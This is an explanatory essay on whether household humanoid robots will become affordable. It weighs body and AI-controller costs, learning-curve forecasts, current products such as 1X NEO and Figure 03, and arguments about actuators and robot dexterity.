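# Whether Household Robots Will Become Affordable: The Costs of the Body and the AI Controller

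## What makes up the cost of a household robot

A household robot is a machine that does physical work in a home. The most common kind, the robot vacuum cleaner, has been on sale since the early 2000s and does a single job on a flat floor. More recently, several companies have begun selling, or at least taking deposits for, robots that could do many jobs, such as folding laundry, loading a dishwasher or carrying things from room to room. Most of these are humanoids, with a head, two arms and usually two legs, because homes already suit the human shape. The best known costs $20,000, about as much as a used car. Whether middle-income households will be able to afford such robots depends on two very different costs, that of the body and that of the AI controller.

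Part of a household robot's cost is its body: the frame, hands, sensors, battery and, above all, the actuators. An actuator is a powered joint made up of a motor, gears, a position sensor and drive electronics. Many actuators contain a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers the motor's speed to increase its turning force. A humanoid needs dozens of joints, and each has to be strong, compact, accurate and durable enough for a very large number of movements.

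The other is the cost of the controller, the AI that turns what the robot senses into movement, along with the computers it runs on and any human help it needs. In recent robots the core of the controller is usually a robot foundation model, a large neural network that engineers train on varied data and then adapt to control robots on many tasks. Training happens before the robot starts work. Inference, the running of the trained model, continues while the robot is active, either on a computer inside the machine or in a data centre. The American-Norwegian company 1X builds a computer module from the chipmaker Nvidia into its home robot NEO, and 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes inference on the robot itself, without heavy use of the cloud. When the AI cannot manage a task, a person elsewhere may steer the robot through its cameras, which is called remote operation. That person's pay is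 also part of the controller's cost.

An estimate from China, where most humanoids are made, gives a rough idea of how the cost is split between the body and the controller. The Chinese commentator 辰聪 (2026) reports it in *机器人进家门？* (roughly, "Robots through the front door?"). Jiang Lei, chief scientist of a state-backed humanoid robot innovation centre, put the cost of one humanoid at around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Computing accounts for 20,000 to 30,000 yuan of that, or 20 to 30%. This figure understates the controller's share because it includes the computing equipment in each robot but not the training of the model or the wages of remote operators.

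### From the parts to the monthly bill

Jiang's estimate also shows how loosely people use the word "cost". It could mean the components of the robot or the finished machine, and the difference may run to thousands of dollars. Four figures need separate names:

- **Parts cost** is what the components of one robot cost its maker. Industry calls it the bill of materials.
- **Production cost** is parts cost plus assembly and factory overhead for one robot.
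- **Selling price** is what the customer pays. The share of it left after production cost is the maker's gross margin.
- **Ownership cost** is everything a household pays for the robot per month or year, including wear, repairs, computing and human help.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot's parts cost $9,000 and that assembly and overhead add $3,000, for a production cost of $12,000. To earn a gross margin of 40%, the maker has to charge $12,000 ÷ 0.6, which is $20,000. The maker has to pay for research, marketing, customer support and the training of the AI out of the $8,000 difference before it makes a profit.

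If the maker keeps its margin at 40%, every $1,000 it saves on parts lowers the price by about $1,670. But a company short of cash can keep the savings instead, and one with rich investors can sell below production cost for years to win customers. A robot's price is therefore weak evidence of its production cost.

Both the body and the controller add costs along this chain, though at different points. The parts cost includes the onboard computer as well as the motors. Training is a fixed cost that the maker spreads over all the robots it sells. A model that costs $100 million to develop adds $10,000 to each robot if the company sells 10,000 of them, and $100 if it sells a million. The maker has to buy or build motors and gears for every robot, so their cost can't be spread this way. Remote operators, and any inference in a data centre, cost money only once the robot is working in someone's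 home, so neither appears in the parts cost.

For a household, the figure that matters in the end is the ownership cost. A simple formula captures most of it:

monthly cost = price ÷ months of life + upkeep + computing and power + hours of human help × hourly pay

In symbols:

*C* = *P*/*L* + *U* + *E* + *h* × *w*

*P* is the selling price, and *L* is the number of months before the robot wears out. *U* is the monthly cost of upkeep (repairs, spare parts, a new battery), and *E* is the monthly cost of computing and electricity. The last term multiplies *h*, the hours per month a person has to help the robot, by *w*, the hourly cost of that person's work.

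If the $20,000 robot lasts five years, its price comes to $333 a month. Upkeep adds $50, computing and power add $30, and five hours of remote help at $20 an hour add $100, for a monthly total of $513. Halving the price would save $167 a month. That is less than the $222 a month added if the full-price robot wore out after three years, or the $300 added if it needed twenty hours of help a month. *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026) likewise argues that a $20,000 robot that people constantly have to rescue may cost a business more than one with a much higher price that reliably finishes its shift.

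Gonzales would judge robots by their cost per useful hour. At $513 a month, a robot that does forty hours of useful housework a month costs about $13 an hour. At ten hours a month, the cost rises to about $51 an hour, more than a human cleaner charges in many places.

The formula leaves out loan interest and the robot's resale value. Omitting resale value matters little for NEO, because 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) forbid customers to resell the robot. With a subscription, the household pays a fee and the maker pays the costs on the right-hand side of the formula. The fee has to cover those costs unless investors make up the difference.

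### How costs fall as output grows

Hopes for cheap robots rest largely on a regularity that the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936, after studying the cost of building aircraft. Each time a factory's cumulative output doubled, the cost of one more aircraft fell by roughly the same percentage. Economists have since found similar patterns in many other products. They call the relation Wright's law, or the learning curve, and write it as

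*c*(*n*) = *c*(1) × *n*^(−*b*)

where *c*(1) is the cost of the first unit, *n* is the number of units produced so far, *c*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*th unit, and *b* is a constant that differs from product to product. Putting 2*n* in place of *n* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), however large *n* already is. The percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

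At a learning rate of 20%, *b* is about 0.32. Each doubling reduces the cost to 80% of its previous level, so ten doublings reduce it to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the starting cost. A robot that costs $12,000 to produce would then cost about $1,300.

Ten doublings multiply cumulative output by 1,024, so an industry that had made 10,000 robots would have to bring its total to about ten million. The early doublings are quick because a young industry has made few robots. 1X has said that its factories can make 10,000 robots a year and that it wants to exceed 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. A tenfold rise in cumulative output is about 3.3 doublings, which at a 20% learning rate would cut the production cost to a little under half of its starting level. Each later halving would require cumulative output to grow another eight- or ninefold.

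The result also depends heavily on the rate. Ten doublings leave 35% of the starting cost at a rate of 10%, but less than 3% at a rate of 30%. Nobody can yet say with much confidence where humanoids fall in that range, because companies have made too few of them for too short a time.

Ordinary improvements in manufacturing produce the curve. Gonzales gives examples from the American company Figure. For its current robot, Figure 03, the company replaced many individually machined parts with cast, moulded and stamped ones, which need expensive tooling but cost little per piece at high volume. Figure says the share of its finished robots that pass their final test at the first attempt had risen above 80% by April 2026. Every robot that fails needs extra labour, so a rising pass rate lowers the average cost even if no component gets cheaper.

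Wright's law summarizes what happened in past industries and may not hold in a new one. It also applies unevenly to a robot's costs, because the cost of each component falls with the cumulative output of that component. Factories already make enormous numbers of cameras and battery cells for phones and cars, so a thousandfold increase in robots might double the cumulative output of cameras and cells only once or twice. Parts bought almost entirely by robot makers have much more room to fall in cost. There is no reason to expect the hourly pay of remote operators to fall as more robots are sold, so that term of the ownership formula shrinks only if each robot needs fewer hours of help.

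### The humanoids on offer to households

Humanoid prices vary enormously, partly because the machines serve different purposes. Gonzales collected the public list prices in August 2026. Figure had published none, but its chief executive, Brett Adcock, had named a likely monthly rate in an interview quoted in *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes* (Durden, 2026). Some household robots on wheels cost less than humanoids.

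| Robot | Price | Purpose | Availability | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Household chores | Pre-order | Gonzales |
| Unitree R1 | $4,900 to $5,900 | Developer's platform | On sale | Gonzales |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | Developer's platform | On sale | Gonzales |
| Figure 03 | About $600 a month (a forecast) | Factory work now, chores planned | No public price | Durden |

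The two cheapest robots in the table, the R1 and G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, are the most likely to mislead readers about the price of a household robot. They can walk, balance and perform athletic stunts, but they don't come ready to do housework, and Unitree sells them mainly to researchers, developers and enthusiasts. A buyer who wanted one to fold laundry would have to find or write the software, and at launch the basic versions came without fingered hands. Their prices show that a company can sell a walking body for less than $6,000, before tax and shipping. They are little guide to the price of a robot that does housework, which needs capable hands and a much better controller.

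NEO is the clearest example of a humanoid that households can order for chores. When 1X opened pre-orders, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch items and switch off lights. Owners could also give it a list of chores, such as folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying, and could book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through any chore it did not know. The robot weighs 30 kilograms and runs for four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

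The $20,000 price includes priority delivery, premium support and a three-year warranty. Merritt reports that the $499-a-month subscription requires a six-month commitment. 1X said at the launch that subscribers would get their robots later than buyers. Forty months of subscription cost about as much as buying the robot. Over the three years of the warranty, a subscriber would pay about $18,000, roughly $2,000 less than a buyer, but the buyer would still have a robot afterward.

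Neither figure is final. A $200 pre-order deposit secures a place on a waiting list. Under the pre-order terms, 1X does not promise when it will invite a customer to complete the purchase, may change the price until it accepts the order, and may cancel a pre-order for any reason. Customers can get their deposit back until fourteen days after the invitation. 1X says it took orders for 10,000 robots in the first five days. Those orders represent $2 million in deposits, compared with $200 million in sales if all those customers bought at full price.

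It is hard to establish whether any paying household has a NEO yet. At the launch in October 2025, 1X said that the first orders would reach homes in 2026, mostly in the United States. When it presented its Californian factory on April 30, 2026, it said only that some customers would get their robot that year and others later. Coverage of the opening, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, repeated the plan to ship to customers in 2026. Full-scale production had begun by then, but 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who were to test the robots at home. The volume was also small. 1X had made 17,000 motors at the factory, and NEO's two hands have a total of 44 movable joints. If each joint has its own motor, 17,000 motors would be enough for fewer than 400 robots.

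At the end of September, 辰聪 wrote that NEO deliveries had slipped to the first quarter of 2027. The delay is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that one unsourced sentence. On November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" but noted that 1X's chief executive had promised robots in homes before the end of the year. Koetsier also reported that 1X employees had taken home a defective NEO head and were using it to control a television. Most likely, NEOs have left the factory but have gone to employees, which would also explain why some descriptions say the robot is already shipping.

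Figure 03 is further from home use. In May 2026 Adcock told the interviewer Molly O'Shea that Figure would "in the near term" lease the robot to homes for about $600 a month. He wanted it to do the laundry and the dishes every day and to tidy the house several times a day. He was describing what he hoped to sell, and gave no contract terms or delivery date. Gonzales reports that Figure had delivered more than 350 of the robots by April. In June the company sent Figure 03 to a BMW car plant in South Carolina to sort parts and move carts.

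Delays are common among the other companies too. In October 2025, both Adcock and Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, planned to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026, according to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025). A year later, Musk was aiming to deliver Tesla's robot, Optimus, to its first customers in late 2027. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), he attributed the delay to hands, durability and AI, so the problems are in both the body and the controller.

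In China, the robot maker UBTECH offers the U1, a lifelike humanoid, starting at 119,800 yuan (about $17,000). On September 28, 2026, 杨 (2026), a reporter for the business newspaper *每日经济新闻*, asked customer service at UBTECH's online shop whether deliveries were late, and was told that the robot was still on pre-sale and none had shipped. UBTECH said the same day that it had begun shipping in batches, in the order customers had booked. It is unclear whether the U1 can do any housework.

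## The case that both body and controller will become cheap

Optimists about robot prices usually reason from the falling costs of solar panels, batteries and computing, rather than from the robots now on sale, and ask what would happen if robot costs fell in the same way. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a short and unusually explicit version of this argument in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which he wrote in a personal capacity in January 2025. He gave order-of-magnitude estimates of what robots would cost once they could do many of the physical jobs that people do. His estimates concern physical work in general rather than housework, but they cover both the body and the controller.

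### From $100,000 to $2,000 a robot

Todd starts with a humanoid that costs about $100,000, in an industry that makes perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes a learning rate of 20%, meaning that the cost falls by 20% each time output doubles. This is the rate for solar energy, and is near the middle of the 5 to 40% range he cites for other industries. A thousandfold rise in output, or about ten doublings, would then bring the cost down to roughly $10,000. That is about what a car costs to make, but a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material, so Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He then doubles this to $2,000, in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

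The first step applies Wright's law to output per year, but the law relates cost to cumulative output, meaning all the robots ever made. Todd's error matters little because the two grow at the same rate when output grows exponentially, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. If annual output doubles every year, cumulative output is about twice the latest year's output. When annual output rises from 10,000 to 10 million, cumulative output therefore rises from about 20,000 to about 20 million, and both increase a thousandfold.

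The shortcut is inaccurate when the growth rate changes. If the industry grew from 10,000 to 10 million robots a year in a single year, cumulative output would rise only about 500-fold, and a robot would cost about $13,500, not the $10,700 the shortcut gives. If output then levelled off at 10 million a year, the shortcut would eventually overstate the cost, because cumulative output would keep rising and costs should keep falling.

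The learning rate matters far more. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the exponent in Wright's law for 51 products. Their estimates imply very different future costs for Todd's $100,000 robot.

| If robots learned like | Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | $280 |
| Solar panels | 23% | $7,200 |
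| Black-and-white televisions | 23% | $7,800 |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | $24,000 |
| Wind turbines | 5% | $61,000 |

Todd's 20% looks reasonable compared with these technologies, but they are a favourable sample. Lafond and colleagues took their data from published learning curves and kept only technologies whose costs had clearly improved. Rockets may be a better comparison for a complicated machine that companies build in small numbers. According to *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), launch cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% for each 1% rise in the cumulative payload sent to space, or 21% per doubling.

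Even the right curve gives only a loose forecast, because costs wander away from it. With steady growth in output, Lafond and colleagues show, the variance of the forecast error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/*m*

where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the learning rate. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. For a ten-year forecast from three yearly changes, about as much history as humanoids have, the second term is more than three times the first. If robot costs were as erratic as those of solar panels, a central forecast of $10,000 would have a likely range of about $4,000 to $26,000, and roughly one outcome in three would fall outside it.

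It is also uncertain whether higher output causes lower costs. Output usually rises over time, so a learning curve may overstate the effect of production by including improvements that would have come anyway. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) separated the effects of production and time by studying American arms production in the Second World War, when orders depended on military need. Production of one Ford armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per vehicle kept falling. Across hundreds of products, they attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to the passage of time.

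This partly supports the optimists, because large orders do lower costs. It also limits how much anyone can speed up the process. If half of a 20% learning curve were due to time, a very rapid thousandfold rise in cumulative output would bring the $100,000 robot down to only about $33,000, and the rest of the fall would take years.

The evidence for a fall from $10,000 to $2,000 is much weaker. It rests on a comparison with cars by weight, which is a crude guide to the cost of precise machinery. Todd does allow for some extra difficulty, since by his figures a car costs about $7 per kilogram to make and an 80-kilogram robot at $2,000 would cost $25 per kilogram. One reader replied to the essay that cars were the wrong comparison altogether, and pointed to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which have many moving parts with tight tolerances and can cost around $3 million. But manufacturers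 make those machines in small numbers, so their prices don't show what a similar machine would cost at ten million a year. In the discussion of Todd's essay on the forum LessWrong, another commenter argued that humanoids need much the same batteries, motors, sensors and tolerances as cars. Neither reader had production data for a humanoid.

### What an hour of robot work would cost

Todd then calculates the robot's cost per hour of work. He assumes that it lasts three years and runs around the clock. He also assumes that upkeep costs a third of the purchase price each year, which doubles the hardware cost over three years. Electricity adds about three cents an hour.

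For the AI, he assumes that a person takes in or puts out about 300 tokens (short chunks of text) a minute, and multiplies by ten to allow for video and checking. That makes 180,000 tokens an hour, which would have cost about $10 with o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. He expects AI algorithms to become about three times as efficient every year. Over six years they would become 729 times as efficient, which would reduce the $10 to about a cent.

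| Cost per hour of work | $10,000 robot, AI at early-2025 cost | $2,000 robot, AI six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Upkeep | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI | $10.00 | $0.01 |
| Total | $10.79 | $0.20 |

The controller accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cost in the first column, so Todd's argument depends mainly on the falling cost of AI. His $10 figure is only a stand-in, since it is the price of a text model rather than a system that moves hands. He also leaves out the pay of remote operators because he assumes the AI can manage alone. The threefold yearly gain applies to a fixed level of ability, so if a robot needs a much larger model to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, the cost will fall by less.

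The think tank RethinkX reaches similar figures by a different method. In *Near-zero cost labor*, Seba, Dorr and Libby divide a robot's lifetime cost by the number of hours it works. They estimate that early humanoids have a lifetime cost of $40,000 to $200,000 and work for about 20,000 hours (7,000 hours a year for three years), which comes to $2 to $10 an hour. They expect this hourly cost to fall at least tenfold every eight years. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) predicts that robot labour will cost less than $1 an hour before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. Its main example is a robot with a lifetime cost of $10,000 that works 22 hours a day for five years, which comes to about 25 cents an hour before electricity and maintenance.

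RethinkX projects costs by date, but something still has to make them fall. If production cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a tenfold fall over eight years requires cumulative output to double about every nine months. Humanoid production has recently grown faster than that. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They think this pace is probably anomalous because it starts from a tiny base. Longer working lives could instead provide part of the reduction in hourly cost. The drop from $2 an hour to 25 cents assumes a quarter of the price and twice the working life.

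Both estimates depend on robots that hardly ever stop, and a home offers nothing like 22 hours of housework a day. With a three-year life, the purchase price alone comes to the following amounts per hour of work:

| Hours of work a day | $40,000 robot | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $1.52 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| 8 | $4.57 | $1.14 | $0.23 |
| 2 | $18.26 | $4.57 | $0.91 |

At two hours a day, which is closer to household use, the $10,000 robot costs about $4.60 an hour, or about $9 with Todd's allowance for upkeep. That is still less than most workers earn in rich countries, but far from the tenfold to hundredfold advantage he describes. A household would also pay most of this cost even if it rarely used the robot. On Todd's assumptions about lifespan and upkeep, a $10,000 robot costs about $550 a month before electricity and AI, and a $2,000 robot about $110. Whether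 a middle-income family could afford one therefore depends largely on the price falling from $10,000 to $2,000, the step with the least evidence behind it.

Optimists can fairly reply that a robot with a light workload should last longer. If it worked two hours a day for ten years, the $10,000 robot would cost $1.37 an hour, or $83 a month. By the same reasoning, Todd's upkeep figure looks low for a robot that runs nonstop. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he expected robot repair shops to be as common as those for cars, and that repairs could lower the hardware's annual cost by extending a robot's life. A commenter replied that an average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, while a car running twenty hours a day would cover about a million and need some 22 times the maintenance. If wear depends mostly on use, household robots will wear out more slowly than factory robots,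 but batteries age even when idle, and a ten-year-old robot might not be able to run current software.

### Who would make ten million robots a year

Todd's $10,000 robot depends on an industry that makes about ten million a year, and the boldest proposal for reaching that scale is to use car factories. The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that car makers could produce a billion human-sized robots a year if they made the same mass of robots as they now make of cars. Todd calculates that 90 million cars of 1,500 kilograms each have the same mass as about 1.7 billion robots of 80 kilograms, and he halves that number to allow for losses in conversion. He thinks the industry might reach this level in under five years. Both men cite the Second World War, when American car makers switched to military production within a few years.

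Estimating potential robot output from factory floor space gives a much lower figure than estimating it from mass. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, compared with about 0.1 cars for a car plant. At that rate, all the world's car plants would produce around 80 million robots a year. The estimate relies on one company's production target, so it could be far off. But the case for a $10,000 robot requires no more than ten million robots a year, about an eighth of that capacity.

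Tesla has now tried converting car assembly lines to robot production. It stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, in May 2026 and took apart their assembly lines in 46 days, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026). At the start of July, the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (2026) reported in *马斯克发布大合照* ("Musk posts a group photo") that a new line for the Optimus robot might be ready. It estimated the refit at about four months, although only two had passed since the last cars left the line. Tesla eventually aims to build a million robots a year there.

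The conversion was quick, but Tesla reused the building more than the machinery. It installed new equipment, some from Germany, and set up dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk warned that output would rise slowly at first. Factory space had little to do with the later delays in customer deliveries.

Todd's fastest timetable also has no precedent. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means a tenfold rise every year. In the wartime cases Denain and Rivière collected, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year after the demand shock, and output of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold. They also considered a surge in demand for humanoids at the end of 2027, with ordinary human managers in charge. In that scenario, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable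 by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if makers of precision gearboxes expand aggressively. If output only doubled each year from its 2025 level, it would pass ten million in the mid-2030s. Todd acknowledges that the scale-up could take much longer without car factories.

AI could speed up robot manufacturing. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the group labels a rough note, describes a first stage in which AI monitors human workers through sensors they wear, such as phones with cameras and microphones, advises them in real time and makes whole factories more efficient. It estimates that output would double from more productive workers, triple from better-run firms and double again as office workers move into manual jobs, for a total gain of about tenfold. This stage requires AI that is very good at planning and instruction but not capable robots, so it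 could begin before AI can control household robots well. The last doubling comes from adding workers without making any of them more productive, so the gain relevant to the cost per robot is closer to sixfold. The tripling is based on comparing top firms with average ones, so a leading robot maker might gain less because it may already be among the best.

In the next stage, robots build more robots. Forethought estimates that their number could initially double in about a year. At Todd's learning rate, that growth would cut costs by about 20% a year, and costs would fall faster later if robots became easier to make. Forethought concedes that a single kind of machine or infrastructure with a slow learning curve could delay the rest.

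All these routes need customers, and the early robots are the most expensive. If a robot costs $100,000 to produce once 20,000 have been made, and that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the next 20 million robots cost about $316 billion to produce, or nearly $16,000 each on average. Households are unlikely to buy the early robots, but factories might, because they can use them for more hours. Before upkeep, a $100,000 robot used over three years costs $3.80 an hour if it works continuously and $46 an hour if it works two hours a day in a home. Factories and warehouses could therefore buy first, and households could follow once the cost had fallen. This is the optimists' best answer to the problem of idle hours, because households would benefit from large-scale production without having to pay for it.

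The answer holds only if humanoids are worth buying for factories. Todd says he is considering robots that can truly substitute for workers, and that demand would be lower if they performed badly. Denain and Rivière say most humanoids currently go to research or marketing. The Robot Report, a trade publication, argued in August 2026 that even round-the-clock use justifies a humanoid in only a few applications. In parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations reached about 1,000 picks an hour, while specialised machines make 1,300 to nearly 3,000.

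In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much this matters. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins. He doubts that it will begin soon, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth owning, and because a simpler machine can often do 90% of the job. Cotra thinks the controller is the bigger obstacle. If she is right, one advance in AI could make many existing robot bodies useful at once, and orders for them would then increase.

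Factory orders would make only some parts of a household robot cheap, though. Large orders would lower the cost of the motors and gearboxes in arms and legs, which a household robot also needs. They would do much less to lower the cost of dexterous hands, which matter more for folding laundry than for moving crates. Todd, like Denain and Rivière, observes that warehouses and light manufacturing can often manage with simple grippers.

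## The case that one of the two will stay expensive

A household has to pay for both the body and the controller, so either one alone could keep robots unaffordable. Suppose a robot lasts five years. If its body cost only $2,000 but a remote operator had to help for twenty hours a month at $20 an hour, the household would pay about $433 a month before upkeep and power. If the AI needed no help but the body cost $40,000, the purchase price alone would be about $667 a month. Some sceptics expect motors, gears and magnets to stay expensive. Others think bodies are already cheap, or soon will be, but that the AI needed to make them useful is a long way off.

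### Why better AI might not make bodies cheaper

For decades, chipmakers made computing cheaper by fitting more transistors on each chip, the trend behind Moore's law. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, argues that gearboxes can't shrink in the same way because they have to carry loads (quoted by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Brooks allows that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be to lift what a person can, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now. A $20,000 robot would then cost $5,000, but Todd's $100,000 robot would still cost $25,000.

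Brooks's estimate accounts only for size, though. The aircraft that Wright studied became cheaper without having to shrink, because manufacturers learned to build them more efficiently. At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls fourfold after just over six doublings of cumulative output, and nothing about gears prevents it from falling further.

In *To make household robots widely available, it's about actuators, not AI*, the journalist James Anderton (2024) also thinks the body is the obstacle, but he is more hopeful that makers can overcome it. He argues that robots will sell widely once they cost about $40,000, because a household could then pay for one in monthly instalments, as it does for a car. The robot would have to be durable enough to sell second-hand. If it kept 40% of its value after five years, it would cost $400 a month before interest, compared with $667 if it kept none. To reach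 that price, he says, makers should "stop thinking like NASA" and replace titanium and carbon fibre with ordinary plastics and aluminium, and they need affordable batteries. Despite his title, Anderton doesn't discuss actuators, and several readers complained about this.

NEO is already priced at half of Anderton's target, yet 1X still plans to have employees guide it through unfamiliar chores. This counts against his claim that AI is not the main issue, but not conclusively. The price may be below what the robot costs to produce, and 1X bans resale, which rules out the second-hand market that Anderton's monthly payments depend on.

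Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* makes a more detailed case that the makers of mechanical parts are unprepared for mass production. The newsletter examines about 530,000 patents on actuators and motion control, found through PatSnap Eureka, a commercial patent-search service. It also recommends that service to readers, so it benefits if patents seem informative. It attributes only 5 to 10% of a humanoid's parts cost to chips and most of the rest to mechanical parts. Jiang's estimate of 20 to 30% for computing suggests a smaller but still large mechanical share.

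Magnets are the newsletter's main example. Humanoid makers use motors with powerful magnets that contain rare earths, a group of metals that come mostly from China. When China restricted exports of these magnets in April 2025, Musk acknowledged that this was limiting Optimus production. Carmakers have known for years how to use less of the scarcest rare earths, yet only 64 of the patents concern one of the main techniques, and no humanoid company is among the ten most active filers of those 64. Home appliance makers, led by the Chinese company Gree, hold most of the patents on a type of motor that needs no rare-earth magnets.

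However, patent counts are a poor measure of manufacturing capacity, and a robot company doesn't need its own patents if it can buy the parts. Gree's patents could even be good news for robot makers, because a company that already mass-produces motors for air conditioners might be able to supply motors for robots too.

The newsletter also warns of a shortfall of more than 80,000 precision gearboxes by 2028, when it expects demand for 100,000 humanoids a year. It says each humanoid has 20 to 30 joints. If each joint needs a gearbox, demand would be two to three million, and a shortfall of 80,000 would be only about 3 or 4% of that. The shortfall would be alarming only if the figure meant complete sets for 80,000 robots. A better reason for concern is that new gearbox capacity takes two to three years to build. Denain and Rivière's highest forecasts also depend on gearbox makers expanding aggressively.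 But such a delay would keep bodies expensive for only a few years.

Unitree's prices are harder to explain if the body is expensive. Evidence Engineering estimates that an actuator now costs $500 to $2,000. Even at $500 each, twenty of them would cost $10,000, well above the selling price of Unitree's R1. Unless Unitree is losing heavily on each robot, it must be getting its actuators for much less. They may be too weak for daily housework or wear out too quickly, but the newsletter itself concludes from Unitree's prices that humanoids can cost far less than Western companies' prices suggest.

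AI may also reduce the cost of the body indirectly. According to *Sunday's Vision-First Robotics Strategy*, a report by the investment research company Sacra, the home robot maker Sunday uses cheap, imprecise actuators. Cameras show where the hand actually is, and the AI corrects the error as the arm moves. If this works in daily use, better AI will let some robots do without a precision gearbox, though it won't make the gearbox itself cheaper. AI can't compensate for a motor that is too weak or wears out.

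Better bodies have helped controllers too. In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error, so it often falls or hits things. Sangbae Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" (*Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff*, 2026). Kim pioneered actuators that sense forces and absorb impacts, which helped make this training practical on real machines.

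### Hands without a sense of touch

Brooks's main objection concerns the controller. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. He objects to teaching robots manual skills largely from video of people at work, an approach Figure and Tesla both adopted in 2025. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over soon have asked him why he bothers.

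His argument starts from earlier successes in machine learning, in which engineers prepared the data or tailored the network to it. They divided recorded speech into short frames and frequency bands, designed image networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and split text into tokens. They could do this because people had already found ways to record sound, images and language for others to hear, see or read later. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

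Human hands depend heavily on touch, which a video of skilled hand movements doesn't record. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes a demonstration from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

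But the woman did light the match. Losing touch slowed down someone who had always relied on it, but that doesn't show that a machine could never learn the task from other information. One reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she can't do everything humanoid companies promise their robots will do, and that without touch nobody could find the right object in a bag they can't see into. He also narrowed his claim, saying that ordinary cameras wouldn't be enough but leaving open whether other sensors could work.

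Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He bases this on a rule of thumb, not on data about humanoids. The rule, which he calls his third law of robotics, is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after it first works in a laboratory. When he made the prediction, he thought no laboratory had come close to real dexterity.

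To illustrate what robots can't do, Brooks had pointed to fifteen everyday tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had recently proposed as a humanoid Olympics. Three months later, the robot AI company Physical Intelligence had completed eleven of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots spread peanut butter and used a key with cameras but no force sensors. Holson, who had thought such tasks would require force sensing, said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras could do. He suggested that a wrist camera reveals how hard the robot is pressing by showing how the rubber fingers and the object bend.

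The result weakens Brooks's argument about touch more than it does his forecast. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The robots also learned each task from people steering them, mostly with less than nine hours of data, and not from videos of human hands. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, instead of at least fifteen. He compares them with Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on the road in 2009 but which he couldn't pay to ride in until 2024. If the Physical Intelligence result counts as the laboratory success that Brooks's rule requires, profitable use would still come no earlier than the mid-2030s.

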